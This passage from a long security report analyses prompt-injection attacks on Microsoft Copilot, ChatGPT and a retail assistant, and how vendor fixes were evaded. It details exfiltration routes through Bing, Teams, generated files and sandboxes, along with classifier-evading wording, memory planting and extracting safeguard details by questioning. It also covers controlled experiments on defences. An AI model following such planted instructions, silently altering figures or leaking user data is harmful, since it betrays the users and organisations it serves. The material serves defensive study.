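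ForcedLeak also relied on a trusted domain, but that domain had expired and Noma could buy it. Microsoft still owned and ran Bing, so checking the list for expired domains would have found nothing wrong. The useful check, which Varonis recommends, is whether any trusted site will fetch an outside address on request. Varonis also recommends neutralising markup as the browser displays it, not afterwards.

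Varonis points out that the attack needed all three stages, so changing any one of them would have broken it. According to Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the company has fully mitigated the flaw and customers don't need to do anything. The record doesn't identify which stage Microsoft changed. If it closed only the relay through Bing, a link could still carry instructions to Copilot, whereas stopping the search page from treating link text as instructions would make the other two weaknesses much harder to reach.

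SearchLeak was related to Reprompt, but Microsoft's fix for Reprompt didn't cover it. The fix was for the consumer assistant, and SearchLeak attacked a different product. Dor Yardeni, Varonis' director of security research, told Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, that SearchLeak "extends the technique to Copilot Enterprise". Varonis' researchers were surprised that it worked there, because they expected the enterprise product to have stronger protection. They had earlier said that Reprompt didn't affect this product, which may still have been correct for the full attack, even though the product had the first weakness that Reprompt exploited.

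SearchLeak bypassed two controls in Microsoft 365 Copilot, one that neutralised markup and one that restricted images, but there is no evidence that Microsoft had added either in response to Reprompt. For these two cases, the published evidence suggests that Microsoft fixed one product while another remained vulnerable. The Next Web therefore goes too far when it describes a run of Copilot disclosures as "each bypassing protections the previous fix was supposed to establish".

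### The disagreement over SearchLeak's severity

Microsoft labelled SearchLeak "Critical", the top rating on its own scale, but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5 out of 10, which counts as medium. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported a score of 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue. The Next Web disputed that figure, writing that the database also showed 6.5.

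A change log reproduced in CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) probably explains the discrepancy. Microsoft's original entry, from 4 June, treated the attack as requiring an action by the victim. An analysis added on 8 June treated it as requiring none and agreed with Microsoft on everything else. For a flaw with SearchLeak's other ratings, the CVSS formula reduces to

$$\text{score} \approx 3.60 + 4.57\,u$$

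rounded up to one decimal place. The value of $u$ is 0.62 if the victim has to do something and 0.85 if not, which gives 6.5 and 7.5 respectively. The whole disagreement is therefore about whether clicking the link counts. It should count, because the attack can't start without it, so Microsoft's score fits better. SearchLeak was not a zero-click attack.

TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* gave a third figure, "10/10 critical", which has no such explanation. TechRadar may have taken Microsoft's top label to mean a top score, but Microsoft's record doesn't support that score.

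The score didn't affect what customers had to do, because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. But it matters to security teams that use scores to decide which disclosed flaws to study. A team with a threshold of 7 would read about SearchLeak or skip it depending on how the scorer classified one click.

### CoSnitch

Varonis reported its third attack in December 2025, about a month before Microsoft fixed Reprompt. The attack, described in *CoSnitch* (2026), again targeted the consumer version of Copilot. This time, a prompt in a link only filled in the text box, and the user still had to press Enter. Varonis found that adding an undocumented setting to the link made the prompt run as soon as the page opened.

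The researchers learned of the setting from Copilot's answers. They kept asking why a prompt couldn't run automatically, and each refusal included some technical explanation. One included the name of the setting and the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. When the researchers built a link with that setting, the prompt ran.

From then on, CoSnitch resembled Reprompt but could reach more data. If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar to Copilot, the prompt could search them. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. Copilot sent the data out in the address of a web page it fetched, as in Reprompt. The prompt kept running after the victim closed the tab.

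Microsoft took much longer to fix CoSnitch than Reprompt. Xakep's *Уязвимости в Microsoft Copilot позволяли извлекать данные из подключенных приложений* (2026) reports that the first protections arrived in February and the full fix on 18 August, eight months after Varonis' report. In its record of the flaw, Microsoft credits one of its employees and another researcher alongside Varonis' Lior Adar. This suggests that Varonis wasn't alone in finding the problem, though Microsoft doesn't specify who found what.

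According to Varonis, the link alone ran the prompt in Reprompt but only filled in the box in CoSnitch, so Microsoft seems to have turned off automatic running at some point. Neither company has published the date of that change, which leaves it unclear whether CoSnitch bypassed the Reprompt fix. If Microsoft made the change as part of that fix, perhaps in stages before January, CoSnitch bypassed it through the undocumented setting. If the change was separate, CoSnitch was a second way of starting a prompt that the Reprompt fix didn't cover.

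The order of events suggests that CoSnitch was a related flaw that the Reprompt fix didn't cover. Varonis had reported CoSnitch before Microsoft finished fixing Reprompt, so nobody designed it to defeat the completed fix. This doesn't make Microsoft's handling look any better, because it had a report of a closely related flaw in the same product while it was still working on the first one. A fix that required a key press before any link could run a prompt would have dealt with both.

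How Microsoft fixed CoSnitch isn't public either. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* speculates that Microsoft told Copilot not to explain its safeguards. That alone would be a poor fix, because the setting would still work for anyone who already knew about it. Disabling the setting in software would stop the attack no matter what Copilot revealed.

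Microsoft gave CoSnitch a CVSS score of 8.8 and SearchLeak 6.5, although both received the highest rating for loss of confidential data. CoSnitch scored higher because Microsoft also rated it high for altering data and disrupting the service, so the score isn't evidence that it exposed more information. An organisation probably had more to lose from SearchLeak, which could search its internal files. Xakep notes that Varonis doesn't claim the automatic setting worked in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

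Varonis also found a way into Copilot's long-term memory that didn't use a prompt in a link. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page made Copilot store an instruction, which applied to later conversations until the user found and deleted it. Responding to CoSnitch with the usual account reset would have left the instruction in place, because changing a password or signing out of every device didn't remove it.

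### A chat box and a search field in one app

Two inputs to the same product can also have different protections. Rein Security claims it found this in a major retailer's shopping assistant, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*. Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, so outsiders can't check its account.

The retailer's app had a chat box and an ordinary search field. A filter on the chat box appeared to keep conversations to shopping. Rein says the search field had weaker filtering, so instructions entered there could reach the assistant without passing the chat box's filter. The assistant could also retrieve outside websites when comparing products, and Rein used this to bring in text that Rein controlled.

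Rein says it then obtained the assistant's internal instructions and information about its tools, and eventually ran its own code in the system behind the app. The firm lists exposed Google Maps keys as the last stage of its five-stage chain. Those keys were in the app's network traffic, so their exposure was an ordinary security flaw and isn't evidence about prompt injection.

Rein found the flaws on 12 March 2026 and reported them the next day. When Rein published its report on 16 July, it said the retailer still hadn't fixed them, so there was no fix to bypass. If Rein is right, the search field was less protected than the chat box because the retailer didn't apply its filter equally to both.

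A developer could easily make this mistake because a search field that once passed a few words to a database can look much the same after a language model starts reading them. SearchLeak began with a similar mismatch, since Microsoft intended the text in the link as a search query. A list of an agent's inputs should therefore include every place from which text reaches the model, even those nobody thinks of as a way to talk to it.

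Sending both fields through the same filter would remove the difference between them, but not any weaknesses in the filter. Rein argues that filters on a model's prompts and answers are insufficient because they don't cover the actions the agent takes in between. That is a fair criticism of a filter used alone. However, Rein began the project to demonstrate this point, and because the retailer applied its filter unevenly, the case can't show how well an evenly applied one would have worked.

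### Rewording the attack on Copilot for Word

A filter that checks wording can fail even when it covers the right input. SC Media reports that the AI agent Manus flagged a planted instruction in an email as suspicious but missed a disguised version, a flaw its owner has since patched. The attack on Copilot for Word is documented more fully because the researcher retested it after each of Microsoft's changes.

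Copilot for Word drafts and edits documents using other files as sources, which the user can attach or Copilot can search for in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, planted instructions in a source document as text that a reader wouldn't notice. The Hacker News reports that Word removes colour and font size before sending a document's text to the model, so the model received the hidden words with the rest of the text.

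In Måløy's test, Copilot halved every financial figure in the report it was drafting and copied the hidden instructions into the finished report, without telling the user about either change. In one version of the test, the user didn't attach the planted document. Copilot found it in OneDrive, outside the folder that held the other sources, and selected it as relevant.

The copied instructions let the attack continue without the original document. Måløy started a new draft and attached only the altered first-quarter report, an ordinary internal file that Copilot had helped write. Copilot halved the figures in the second-quarter report as well and copied the instructions again.

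This makes the common advice to distrust outside documents much less effective. Following it might stop the first planted file, but an employee has little reason to distrust last quarter's report from a colleague. The wrong figures would also be hard to trace, because the outside document may not be among the later report's sources. And since the attack doesn't send any data out, closing every exfiltration channel wouldn't stop it.

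iTnews calls the attack a self-propagating worm, which makes it sound more automatic than it is. The Hacker News explains that it can't spread by itself, because someone has to use Copilot to draft or edit with an affected file among the sources each time. An office that builds each report from the previous one would do this routinely, but the text couldn't race through a company unaided.

Måløy and Microsoft spent nearly five months on the problem before he published.

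| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour |
| Early April | Måløy finds that the original wording no longer works |
| Between April and July | A reworded version works, and Microsoft opens a second case |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduces the full attack on GPT-5.6 with modified wording |
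| 28 July | Måløy reproduces the same class of attack again and publishes his findings |

The reworded version bypassed the fix. Måløy confirmed that his first wording had stopped working, then got the same result in the same product by using new wording through the same input channel. The evidence comes mainly from him, and he has withheld the exact text, so other researchers can't repeat the test precisely. But Microsoft opened its second case a day after he reported the new version, which suggests that it took the report seriously.

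What stopped the original wording is less clear. The Hacker News describes a mitigation that blocked it, while iTnews says Måløy noticed the change after Microsoft released a new editing feature in Word. Microsoft may have included a specific block in that release, or the new feature may have handled the text differently. Either way, the change depended on how Måløy had phrased the instructions.

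The model upgrade is harder to assess. Microsoft moved Copilot to GPT-5.5, but Måløy's test the next day used the newer GPT-5.6. He had also changed the wording, so it isn't known whether his earlier version would still have worked. The upgrade may have made Copilot more resistant to some instructions, but it clearly didn't end this kind of attack, and neither did the newer model.

How easily Måløy found each new version is also unknown. He succeeded within a day of the upgrade, which suggests it wasn't very difficult for someone who had studied the system for months. As with Zenity's emails, the accounts omit failed attempts, so they can't show whether Microsoft's changes made the attack less reliable.

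Måløy argues that blocking particular wordings can't solve the problem, because a model has to process an attacker's text to judge it, and the text may influence that judgement. He thinks a separate detector in front of the model would have the same weakness, since it would need to be roughly as capable as the model it protects.

His argument is strong against any promise of perfect detection but weaker against other defences, because some useful changes don't require a model to recognise an attack. For example, Word could discard text that a reader can't see before passing a document to Copilot, or leave hidden text out of new drafts. These rules wouldn't stop a visible instruction from changing a figure, but they would make it harder for an instruction to spread unnoticed from one document to the next. Word could also show the user every number that differs from its source.

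Microsoft has accepted similar reasoning for another part of Copilot. The Hacker News quotes a June post about AI memory in which the company wrote that "Prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary" and recommended that deterministic software control access to memory. Its two changes to Copilot for Word reportedly relied instead on recognising a wording and on a better model.

The Hacker News found no public CVE entry or separate Microsoft advisory for the Word attack, so an organisation that follows only official notices could have missed it. Måløy says customers cannot fully fix the problem themselves, but he advises them to check source documents before using Copilot and to review its drafts before sharing them. For a financial report, that means comparing the figures with the original records, because a previous report may contain the same error.

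Måløy found two other Copilot flaws in 2026. In June, he showed that a web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory when a user asked for a summary, much as Varonis did in CoSnitch. Microsoft fixed this for every customer, with no action needed on their part. He also showed that hidden instructions in outside emails could make Copilot in Outlook misstate meeting times, put internal material into replies to an attacker, or falsely report a cyberattack. Microsoft's fix for the Outlook flaw, CVE-2026-55145, works only if an organisation has turned on a setting that marks email from external senders.

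## Disclosed cases: fixes evaded through another way of sending data out

Måløy's hidden instructions reached Copilot in Outlook through an external email. External emails were also the main input channel in a series of attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT. After the vendors issued fixes, researchers kept using email but found other ways to get the data out.

Sending data out another way still counts as evading a fix, because the fix is meant to keep data from leaving. Suppose a stranger's email gets the furniture company's agent to put customer records into the address of an image, and the vendor responds by stopping the agent from loading outside images. If a similar email can then make the agent save the records in the folder that customers can open, the stranger gets the same data even though the image block works. The second attack is an uncovered sibling of the first,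 because the vendor's fix didn't change what the agent can save in that folder.

### EchoLeak

Before Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant material and adds it to the context window. That material can include a stranger's email. The security firm Aim Security used this in EchoLeak, an attack reported on 11 June 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*). The victim only had to ask Copilot about a subject the email covered, without opening the email or clicking anything.

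An attacker can't know what an employee will ask. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* explains that an attacker could improve the odds by sending many emails on different subjects. One long email could also work if it covered enough common topics, such as staff onboarding and leave.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack as a chain of bypasses. It got past three of Microsoft's controls:

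1. An injection classifier checked incoming text. Aim worded its instructions as if they were for the person receiving the email, not for an AI, and the classifier missed them.
2. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it overlooked links written in a less common style. Aim used this style for an image, which the victim's browser loaded automatically.
3. A Content Security Policy allowed the browser to load images only from a list of Microsoft domains. One of them belonged to Teams, which has a service that fetches images from other sites to show previews of links. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted Aim's server, passing on the stolen data in the image's address.

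Aim told SC Media that the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, had a CVSS score of 9.3. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers didn't need to do anything. According to BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*, Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. It isn't clear from these accounts which of the three controls Microsoft strengthened.

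Accounts also differ on when Microsoft began restricting images. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) dates the restriction after EchoLeak, but SC Media described it in 2025 as one of the controls that EchoLeak had bypassed. SC Media's account is more convincing, because Aim would not have needed to go through Teams if the browser could load images from anywhere. Microsoft may have tightened its list of allowed sources afterwards. Either way, it knew by early 2025 that a service on the list could send data to a server that wasn't on it.

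*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that Aim disclosed to Microsoft several chains for carrying out the attack. Aim called the general technique an "LLM scope violation" and expected it to work on other assistants that read outside text alongside private data.

### ReLeak

Cato Networks, a network and AI security vendor, bought Aim in September 2025, and the same research team tested Copilot again. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks, which the team found using AI agents that wrote and revised test prompts.

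Each attack began with an email that Copilot retrieved while handling an ordinary request, and Microsoft's injection defences again failed to stop it. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Copilot didn't follow direct commands in an email but could be made to follow instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Aim had got past the classifier in much the same way in 2025, by writing as if to a person. An email that read like normal office correspondence could still get through, though Microsoft may well have improved its detection in the meantime.

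The three attacks differed in which part of Microsoft's system sent the data out.

| What contacted the attacker's server | CVE number | Patched in 2026 | Public CVE record at disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, to fetch an image | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November | No |
| Background processing of a generated file | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November | No |
| Code running in Copilot's sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September | Yes, with a CVSS score of 8.6 |

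The patch dates come from Cato's timeline, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The two flaws patched in November had reserved numbers in the register but no published details yet. A security team that relied on the register would have learned of only one of the three flaws.

#### An image fetched by Bing

The attack through Bing closely resembled EchoLeak. Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image, the employee's browser tried to load the image, and Bing fetched it from the attacker's server. The browser never contacted a server outside its permitted list.

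Fadilpašić writes that Teams fetched the image, but Infosecurity Magazine, Punto Informatico and Antipov (2026, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*) all name Bing. Bing is very likely correct, since Antipov also compares this route to SearchLeak, an earlier Varonis attack that relayed data through Bing after a click. Fadilpašić may have confused the attack with EchoLeak.

ReLeak's resemblance to SearchLeak suggests that Microsoft's earlier fix was too narrow. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by 4 June 2026, and Cato sent its first ReLeak report on 29 July. Either Microsoft had fixed a different stage of SearchLeak and left the relay open, or Cato had found another way to make Bing fetch an outside address. In both cases, Bing could still pass data to an outside server eight weeks after the fix.

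#### A file that nobody opened

In the second attack, the email made Copilot create a file containing a web address with stolen data in it, and save the file to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's servers, which process new files in the background, then requested the address. Cato's team reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

Antipov reports that the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee had closed the chat and never opened the document. Restricting images in the browser couldn't have prevented this, because the browser played no part in the request.

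Microsoft's own software sent the data out while handling the generated file, so even an organisation that had carefully restricted access to all its documents would have been exposed. This differs from the usual concern about generated files, which is that outsiders can read them, as with the furniture company's shared folder.

#### Code in a sandbox

Copilot's code interpreter runs Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet, in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. According to Antipov, Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that such sandboxes had no incoming or outgoing network traffic. Cato's researchers got around the restriction and had the code send data directly to an outside server.

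A customer who had read the documentation could reasonably have left the sandbox off a list of ways data could get out. Microsoft patched this flaw first, and its severity score later rose from 7.4 to 8.6. Agents built with Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

#### Two months with two exits open

Each of the three ways of sending data out worked on its own. Cato's team thought an attacker could combine them but didn't demonstrate all three together. An attacker would have little reason to combine them, since one is enough to steal the data, but having three makes the attack harder to block.

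Microsoft stopped data from leaving through the sandbox on 17 September, but data could still leave through Bing and the processing of generated files. Microsoft closed the file route on 11 November and the Bing route four days later, so two of the three known routes stayed open for nearly eight weeks. Cato didn't publish until after the last patch, which made it less likely that anyone else would use these routes.

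Infosecurity Magazine says Microsoft responded promptly. This is fair for the sandbox flaw, which Microsoft patched between four and seven weeks after Cato reported it. The other two flaws took about 12 to 16 weeks to fix. These figures are ranges because Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and the accounts don't give a date for each one. Repairing a service like Bing may take longer because many other products could depend on it to fetch images.

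Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They have an interest in saying so, but Microsoft patched all three flaws, and three separate ways to steal data through one email are hard to dismiss. Cato said it knew of no affected customers.

The EchoLeak fix may also have been better when Microsoft made it than it looks now. According to Antipov, some of the new ways to send data out come from abilities that Copilot has gained since, so the fix may have covered most of the ways that existed in May 2025. New features can make a product easier to attack again even if nobody weakens the original fix, so someone has to check whether the old restrictions apply to each new feature before customers start using it.

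### ShadowLeak

*ShadowLeak*, published by the security company Radware on 18 September 2025, describes an attack that extracts data from ChatGPT without using an image. In the example, an employee has connected ChatGPT to a Gmail account and allowed it to browse the web. An attacker sends the employee an email containing hidden instructions, perhaps as white text on a white background. When the employee asks for a summary of the day's emails, ChatGPT follows the instructions, adds personal details from the mailbox to a web address and requests the page.

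ChatGPT made this request from OpenAI's servers. EchoLeak had depended on the victim's browser, so Microsoft could restrict images there and the victim's employer had some network traffic to examine. In ShadowLeak, nothing suspicious crossed the employer's network. Radware points out that a company's own list of permitted websites wouldn't have helped for this reason. It recommends logging every action an agent takes, but customers depend on OpenAI to log requests made from its servers.

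ReLeak was similarly hard for customers to see. The attacks that used generated files and the sandbox sent data from Microsoft's systems. In the attack through Bing, an employer could have seen at most a browser contacting Bing, which is routine in most offices.

Radware also gives a rough success rate, which is unusual for a disclosed case. A simple instruction with a plain web address worked about half the time. Adding urgency and making the address look like part of a compliance check improved the results considerably, but Radware doesn't give the improved rate or the number of runs. A customer who tried the simple version once would have had about an even chance of seeing it fail, and could have wrongly concluded that the account was safe.

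An employee couldn't have prevented the attack by being careful, but an organisation could have disconnected the mailbox or turned off browsing, and OpenAI could change how ChatGPT made requests. Radware therefore goes too far when it says that the lack of a click makes the flaw "impossible to prevent". OpenAI had confirmed and fixed the flaw by the time Radware published its findings on 18 September, but Radware doesn't describe the fix or give its date.

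### ZombieAgent

Radware then found another way to get data out of ChatGPT, described in SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*. By then, ChatGPT could open a web address that someone had supplied, but a rule barred it from changing the address to add data such as a customer's name or a password.

The rule was probably the ShadowLeak fix, or part of it, although SecurityWeek doesn't say so. ShadowLeak worked by adding data to a supplied address, so an effective version of the rule can't have been in force at the time. If the rule was at least part of the fix, ZombieAgent was a bypass, because it sent data through the same kind of web request that OpenAI had just restricted.

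ZombieAgent sent data out without changing any web addresses. The attacker's email contained a set of complete addresses and instructions for which ones ChatGPT should open, depending on what it found in the mailbox. None of the addresses contained anything secret, but the attacker learned the data from which ones ChatGPT opened and in what order.

This is a larger version of the one-bit leak that Microsoft had warned about, through an agent's choice to use a tool or not. A choice among more options reveals more. If an agent makes $m$ requests and picks one of $n$ addresses each time, the sequence can reveal up to

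$$m \log_2 n \text{ bits.}$$

Limiting the number of requests therefore reduces the damage but may not prevent it. Suppose a vendor allows an agent only ten requests per conversation, to at most eight different addresses. The sequence of addresses could still reveal 30 bits. At that rate, stealing a whole mailbox would be slow, but a six-digit login code contains only about 20 bits, so an attacker could still get one.

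Radware also demonstrated the attack with a file the user shared with ChatGPT. In that version, data left both through OpenAI's servers and through an image in the answer, which a rule about changing links evidently didn't prevent. In another version, ChatGPT collected recent email addresses from the inbox so the attack could spread to their owners.

In a further test, Radware made the attack last beyond one conversation by using a shared file to plant rules in ChatGPT's long-term memory. ChatGPT normally couldn't use this memory in the same chat as connected apps such as Gmail. But according to SecurityWeek, once the rules were planted, ChatGPT consulted its memory before answering each message, and the rules made it read the attacker's email and carry out the instructions there. The attacker could presumably change those instructions by sending a new email, without getting another file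 to the victim.

Radware reported these problems in September 2025, the same month it published ShadowLeak, and OpenAI released a fix on 16 December. SecurityWeek doesn't describe what OpenAI changed. If ChatGPT can no longer open any address from an email or a file, neither ShadowLeak nor the email version of ZombieAgent would work, but users also couldn't have it follow those links for them. If the fix only helps ChatGPT recognise suspicious lists of addresses, a less obvious list might still get through.

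### How far each fix reached

| Change | What it stopped | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft limits Copilot's images to its own domains (before EchoLeak) | The browser loading an image straight from an attacker's server | Microsoft services that fetch outside images on request |
| Microsoft fixes EchoLeak, May 2025 | The reported chain through Teams | Emails that read like normal requests, and the relay through Bing |
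| Microsoft patches the sandbox, 17 September 2026 | Code sending data directly to an outside server | Bing and generated files |
| Microsoft patches file processing, 11 November 2026 | Requests made while processing a new file | Bing |
| Microsoft patches the relay through Bing, 15 November 2026 | The last exit that Cato reported | No further exit is publicly known; whether planted emails still work is unclear |
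| OpenAI stops ChatGPT from changing supplied addresses, probably by September 2025 | Adding stolen data to an address | Choosing among finished addresses, and images |
| OpenAI fixes ZombieAgent, 16 December 2025 | The attacks Radware reported | Unclear, because the change isn't public |

Most of these gaps arose because the fix covered only some of the ways data could be sent out. Microsoft's list of permitted image sources applied to the user's browser but not to Bing's servers or the software that processed new files, which could also make requests. OpenAI's rule restricted how ChatGPT wrote an address but not which addresses it opened. Similarly, Salesforce's Trusted URLs control failed to stop SalesBleed from sending data through internet address lookups.

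The sandbox is a partial exception because it already had its own network restriction, which Cato's researchers got around. Microsoft needed to repair that restriction rather than extend a rule from somewhere else.

Infosecurity Magazine identifies the underlying flaw in ReLeak as Copilot's failure to tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. If Microsoft could fix that, a planted email couldn't use any route to send data out. But Microsoft's defences against planted instructions failed in both EchoLeak and ReLeak, so it makes sense to secure those routes as well, provided that the controls cover all of them.

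Finding every way to send data out requires checking more than the part of the product that leaked. After EchoLeak, the obvious part to check was the Teams service that had fetched the image. A broader search would have included other services on the permitted list that could fetch an outside address, such as Bing. It would also have included parts of Copilot that could contact the internet without using the browser, such as generated files and the sandbox once Copilot had those features.

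Rules requiring human approval can have the same kind of gap. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks, asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor, a security company, found that Cowork skipped this step when the message was addressed to the person using it. Such a message can still leak data, because messaging apps often contact any web address in a message to show a preview, and data in the address goes out with the request. PromptArmor compares the problem to its earlier research on such previews and treats it as a risk in the product's design, not a specific bug. It published its findings so that users would know what they were accepting. It also reported to Microsoft a separate flaw that let data leave Cowork's sandbox directly.

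## Controlled experiments on whether a defence carries over between channels

In the disclosed cases, too much changed at once to tell exactly why a variant worked. Between EchoLeak and ReLeak, for example, both the emails and Copilot changed. In a controlled experiment, researchers build their own test agent, change one thing and repeat the test hundreds of times. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of runs in which the agent follows the planted instructions.

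### The same text in four wrappings

Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026), in *TRACER*, tested whether a model that has learned to resist attacks through one channel also resists them through another. They used school mathematics problems and a small open model from the Qwen family, with 3 billion parameters. Each test had three steps:

1. The model solved a problem.
2. It received text meant to change its answer. This could be a false worked solution, a supposedly verified result, or an order to drop its earlier reasoning.
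3. It answered the problem again.

The team could present the same text as a follow-up message in the conversation, a retrieved document, a tool's output or a message from another agent. An attack succeeded if the model's first answer was right and its second was wrong. For channel $c$, the success rate was

$$\text{ASR}_c = \frac{|A \cap B_c|}{|A|}$$

where $A$ is the set of problems that the model solved before the attack, $B_c$ is the set that it got wrong after an attack through channel $c$, and the bars count the problems in a set. The formula leaves out problems that the model got wrong at the start, so poor mathematics doesn't count as poor security.

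The main result comes from six snapshots of a model in training, all trained only against attacks in follow-up messages. Attacks in follow-up messages succeeded in 173 of 960 cases (18%). The same attacks succeeded in 509 of 960 cases (53%) when placed in retrieved documents. Because the attacks didn't change, the way the team presented them must have caused the difference. The 960 cases probably repeat the same problems once per snapshot, which would make the paper's margins of error of about three points too narrow, but the 35-point gap is far too large for that to matter.

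Part of the gap existed before any training. Attacks on the original 3B model succeeded 41.4% of the time in follow-up messages and 65.5% in documents. If the six snapshots started from this model, which seems likely, training cut the success rate by about 23 percentage points for follow-ups and 12 for documents, so roughly half the benefit carried over. Attacks in documents still succeeded more than half the time after training.

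Four other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, had similar gaps without any special training. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each showed a difference of 22 to 27 points between its most and least vulnerable channels. Attacks through follow-up messages were the least effective in all four.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to documents and tool outputs because they look authoritative. They add that formatting and position also changed with the channel and could explain some of the effect. Their result seems to conflict with the finding by Ye and colleagues that planted commands work best when a model identifies them as user text, since a follow-up message is user text. The task may explain the difference, because changing an answer to a problem takes persuasion, and a document may persuade better than a casual remark. But explicit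 commands also worked better in documents than in follow-ups, so the task can't fully explain it.

### Training on one channel or several

The team's training method, also called TRACER, repeats the three-step test with a channel chosen at random from a set that the trainer selects. Half of the reward for the model's second response depends on a correct answer and valid reasoning steps. The rest depends on keeping what was right in the first solution, changing the answer only when the new information is valid, and not becoming long-winded. A separate penalty applies when false information draws the model away from a correct first solution. About 15% of the training examples contained harmless text, so the model couldn't do well by ignoring everything it received.

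Training on documents alone reduced the success rate of attacks in documents from 65.5% to 6.1%, and the model still solved about 80% of problems when it was not under attack. Rewarding only correct answers would have reduced the rate to 21.3%. The full reward reduced it to 13.8%, and the penalty accounted for the difference.

The protection was much weaker in channels that the training had left out, as these attack success rates for the 3B model show.

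| Channels used in training | Follow-up message | Retrieved document | Tool output | Agent message | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 65.5% | 59.4% | 46.5% | 53.2% |
| Documents | 14.5% | 6.1% | 25.7% | 26.5% | 18.2% |
| Tool outputs | 20.0% | 20.2% | 15.0% | 15.8% | 17.8% |
| Agent messages | 19.6% | 15.7% | 26.3% | 18.4% | 20.0% |
| Documents and tool outputs | 11.3% | 5.2% | 21.7% | 17.5% | 13.9% |

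Training on any one channel helped in all four, so a defence can partly carry over. But a vendor that trained and tested only on documents would report a rate of 6%, while a customer whose agent reads tool outputs would face a rate four times as high.

Joint training on documents and tool outputs gave the best average result, but not the best result in every channel. Attacks in tool outputs succeeded 21.7% of the time against the jointly trained model, compared with 15.0% against the model trained on tool outputs alone. The joint model may have seen too few examples of each kind. The difference could also be chance, since figures like these are based on only about 160 problems, and Mishra and colleagues warn against reading much into such small gaps.

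A larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, did better. One pass through the training examples, again with documents only, lowered its average across the four channels to 9.4%. Further passes raised it to 10.8%, so a team that wants broad protection may need to stop training early.

These experiments provide strong evidence that the channel affects whether an attack works. The size of the effect is specific to small models answering mathematics problems, with no tools to call and no data to leak. The team trained only Qwen models with its method. Readers cannot estimate from these figures how often a planted email would succeed against an agent built on Copilot Studio.

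### Six defences in a simulated bank

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, tested agents that did have tools. They put nine open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to work in a simulated bank, where planted text could make them move money. The text arrived in the results of the agents' own tool calls and took four forms:

- a plain instruction to do a different task
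- a command to disregard earlier instructions
- an instruction embedded in ordinary content, such as a note on a transaction
- an instruction disguised to get past filters

Each form had 144 test cases, 576 in total. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 82% of cases against the most resistant model, Qwen-3-14B, and in every case against three of the others.

The team then compared six defences: adding a warning to the prompt, repeating the user's request after the outside text (the sandwich method), paraphrasing the outside text, filtering it by keyword, using a second model to judge it, and marking it with Microsoft's Spotlighting. On both 14B Qwen models, the overall attack success rate was higher with each of the six defences than with no defence.

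This finding needs some caution. Attacks on the older model, Qwen-2.5-14B, already succeeded 97.4% of the time, and the defences added only 6 to 15 successful attacks in 576 cases. The sandwich method added about 6 on Qwen-3-14B. Differences this small could easily come from chance, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

Spotlighting raised the attack success rate on Qwen-3-14B from 81.9% to 88.7%, or about 39 more successful attacks, which is harder to dismiss. Zhu and colleagues think the added instructions may distract the model. That could explain the increase when a defence adds a warning or a marker. It is less convincing for the keyword filter, which also raised the rate by more than four points but has no obvious way to make an agent more likely to follow injected instructions. It is safer to conclude that none of the six defences gave useful protection in this setting.

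A defence could also make one form of attack less successful and another more so. On Qwen-3-14B, the sandwich method reduced the success rate of disguised instructions from 93.1% to 88.2% but raised that of instructions embedded in ordinary content from 68.1% to 73.6%. A vendor that tested the method only against disguised instructions would have recorded an improvement and missed the increase.

Zhu and colleagues had more success with classifiers that read a model's internal activity. For Qwen-3-8B, a classifier caught 97.4% of successful attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of normal runs. But the test cases came from the same four kinds of attack as the training cases, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would detect a new kind. The classifier also needs access to the model's internal activity, which customers of commercial platforms seldom have.

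### Tickets, logs and chat messages

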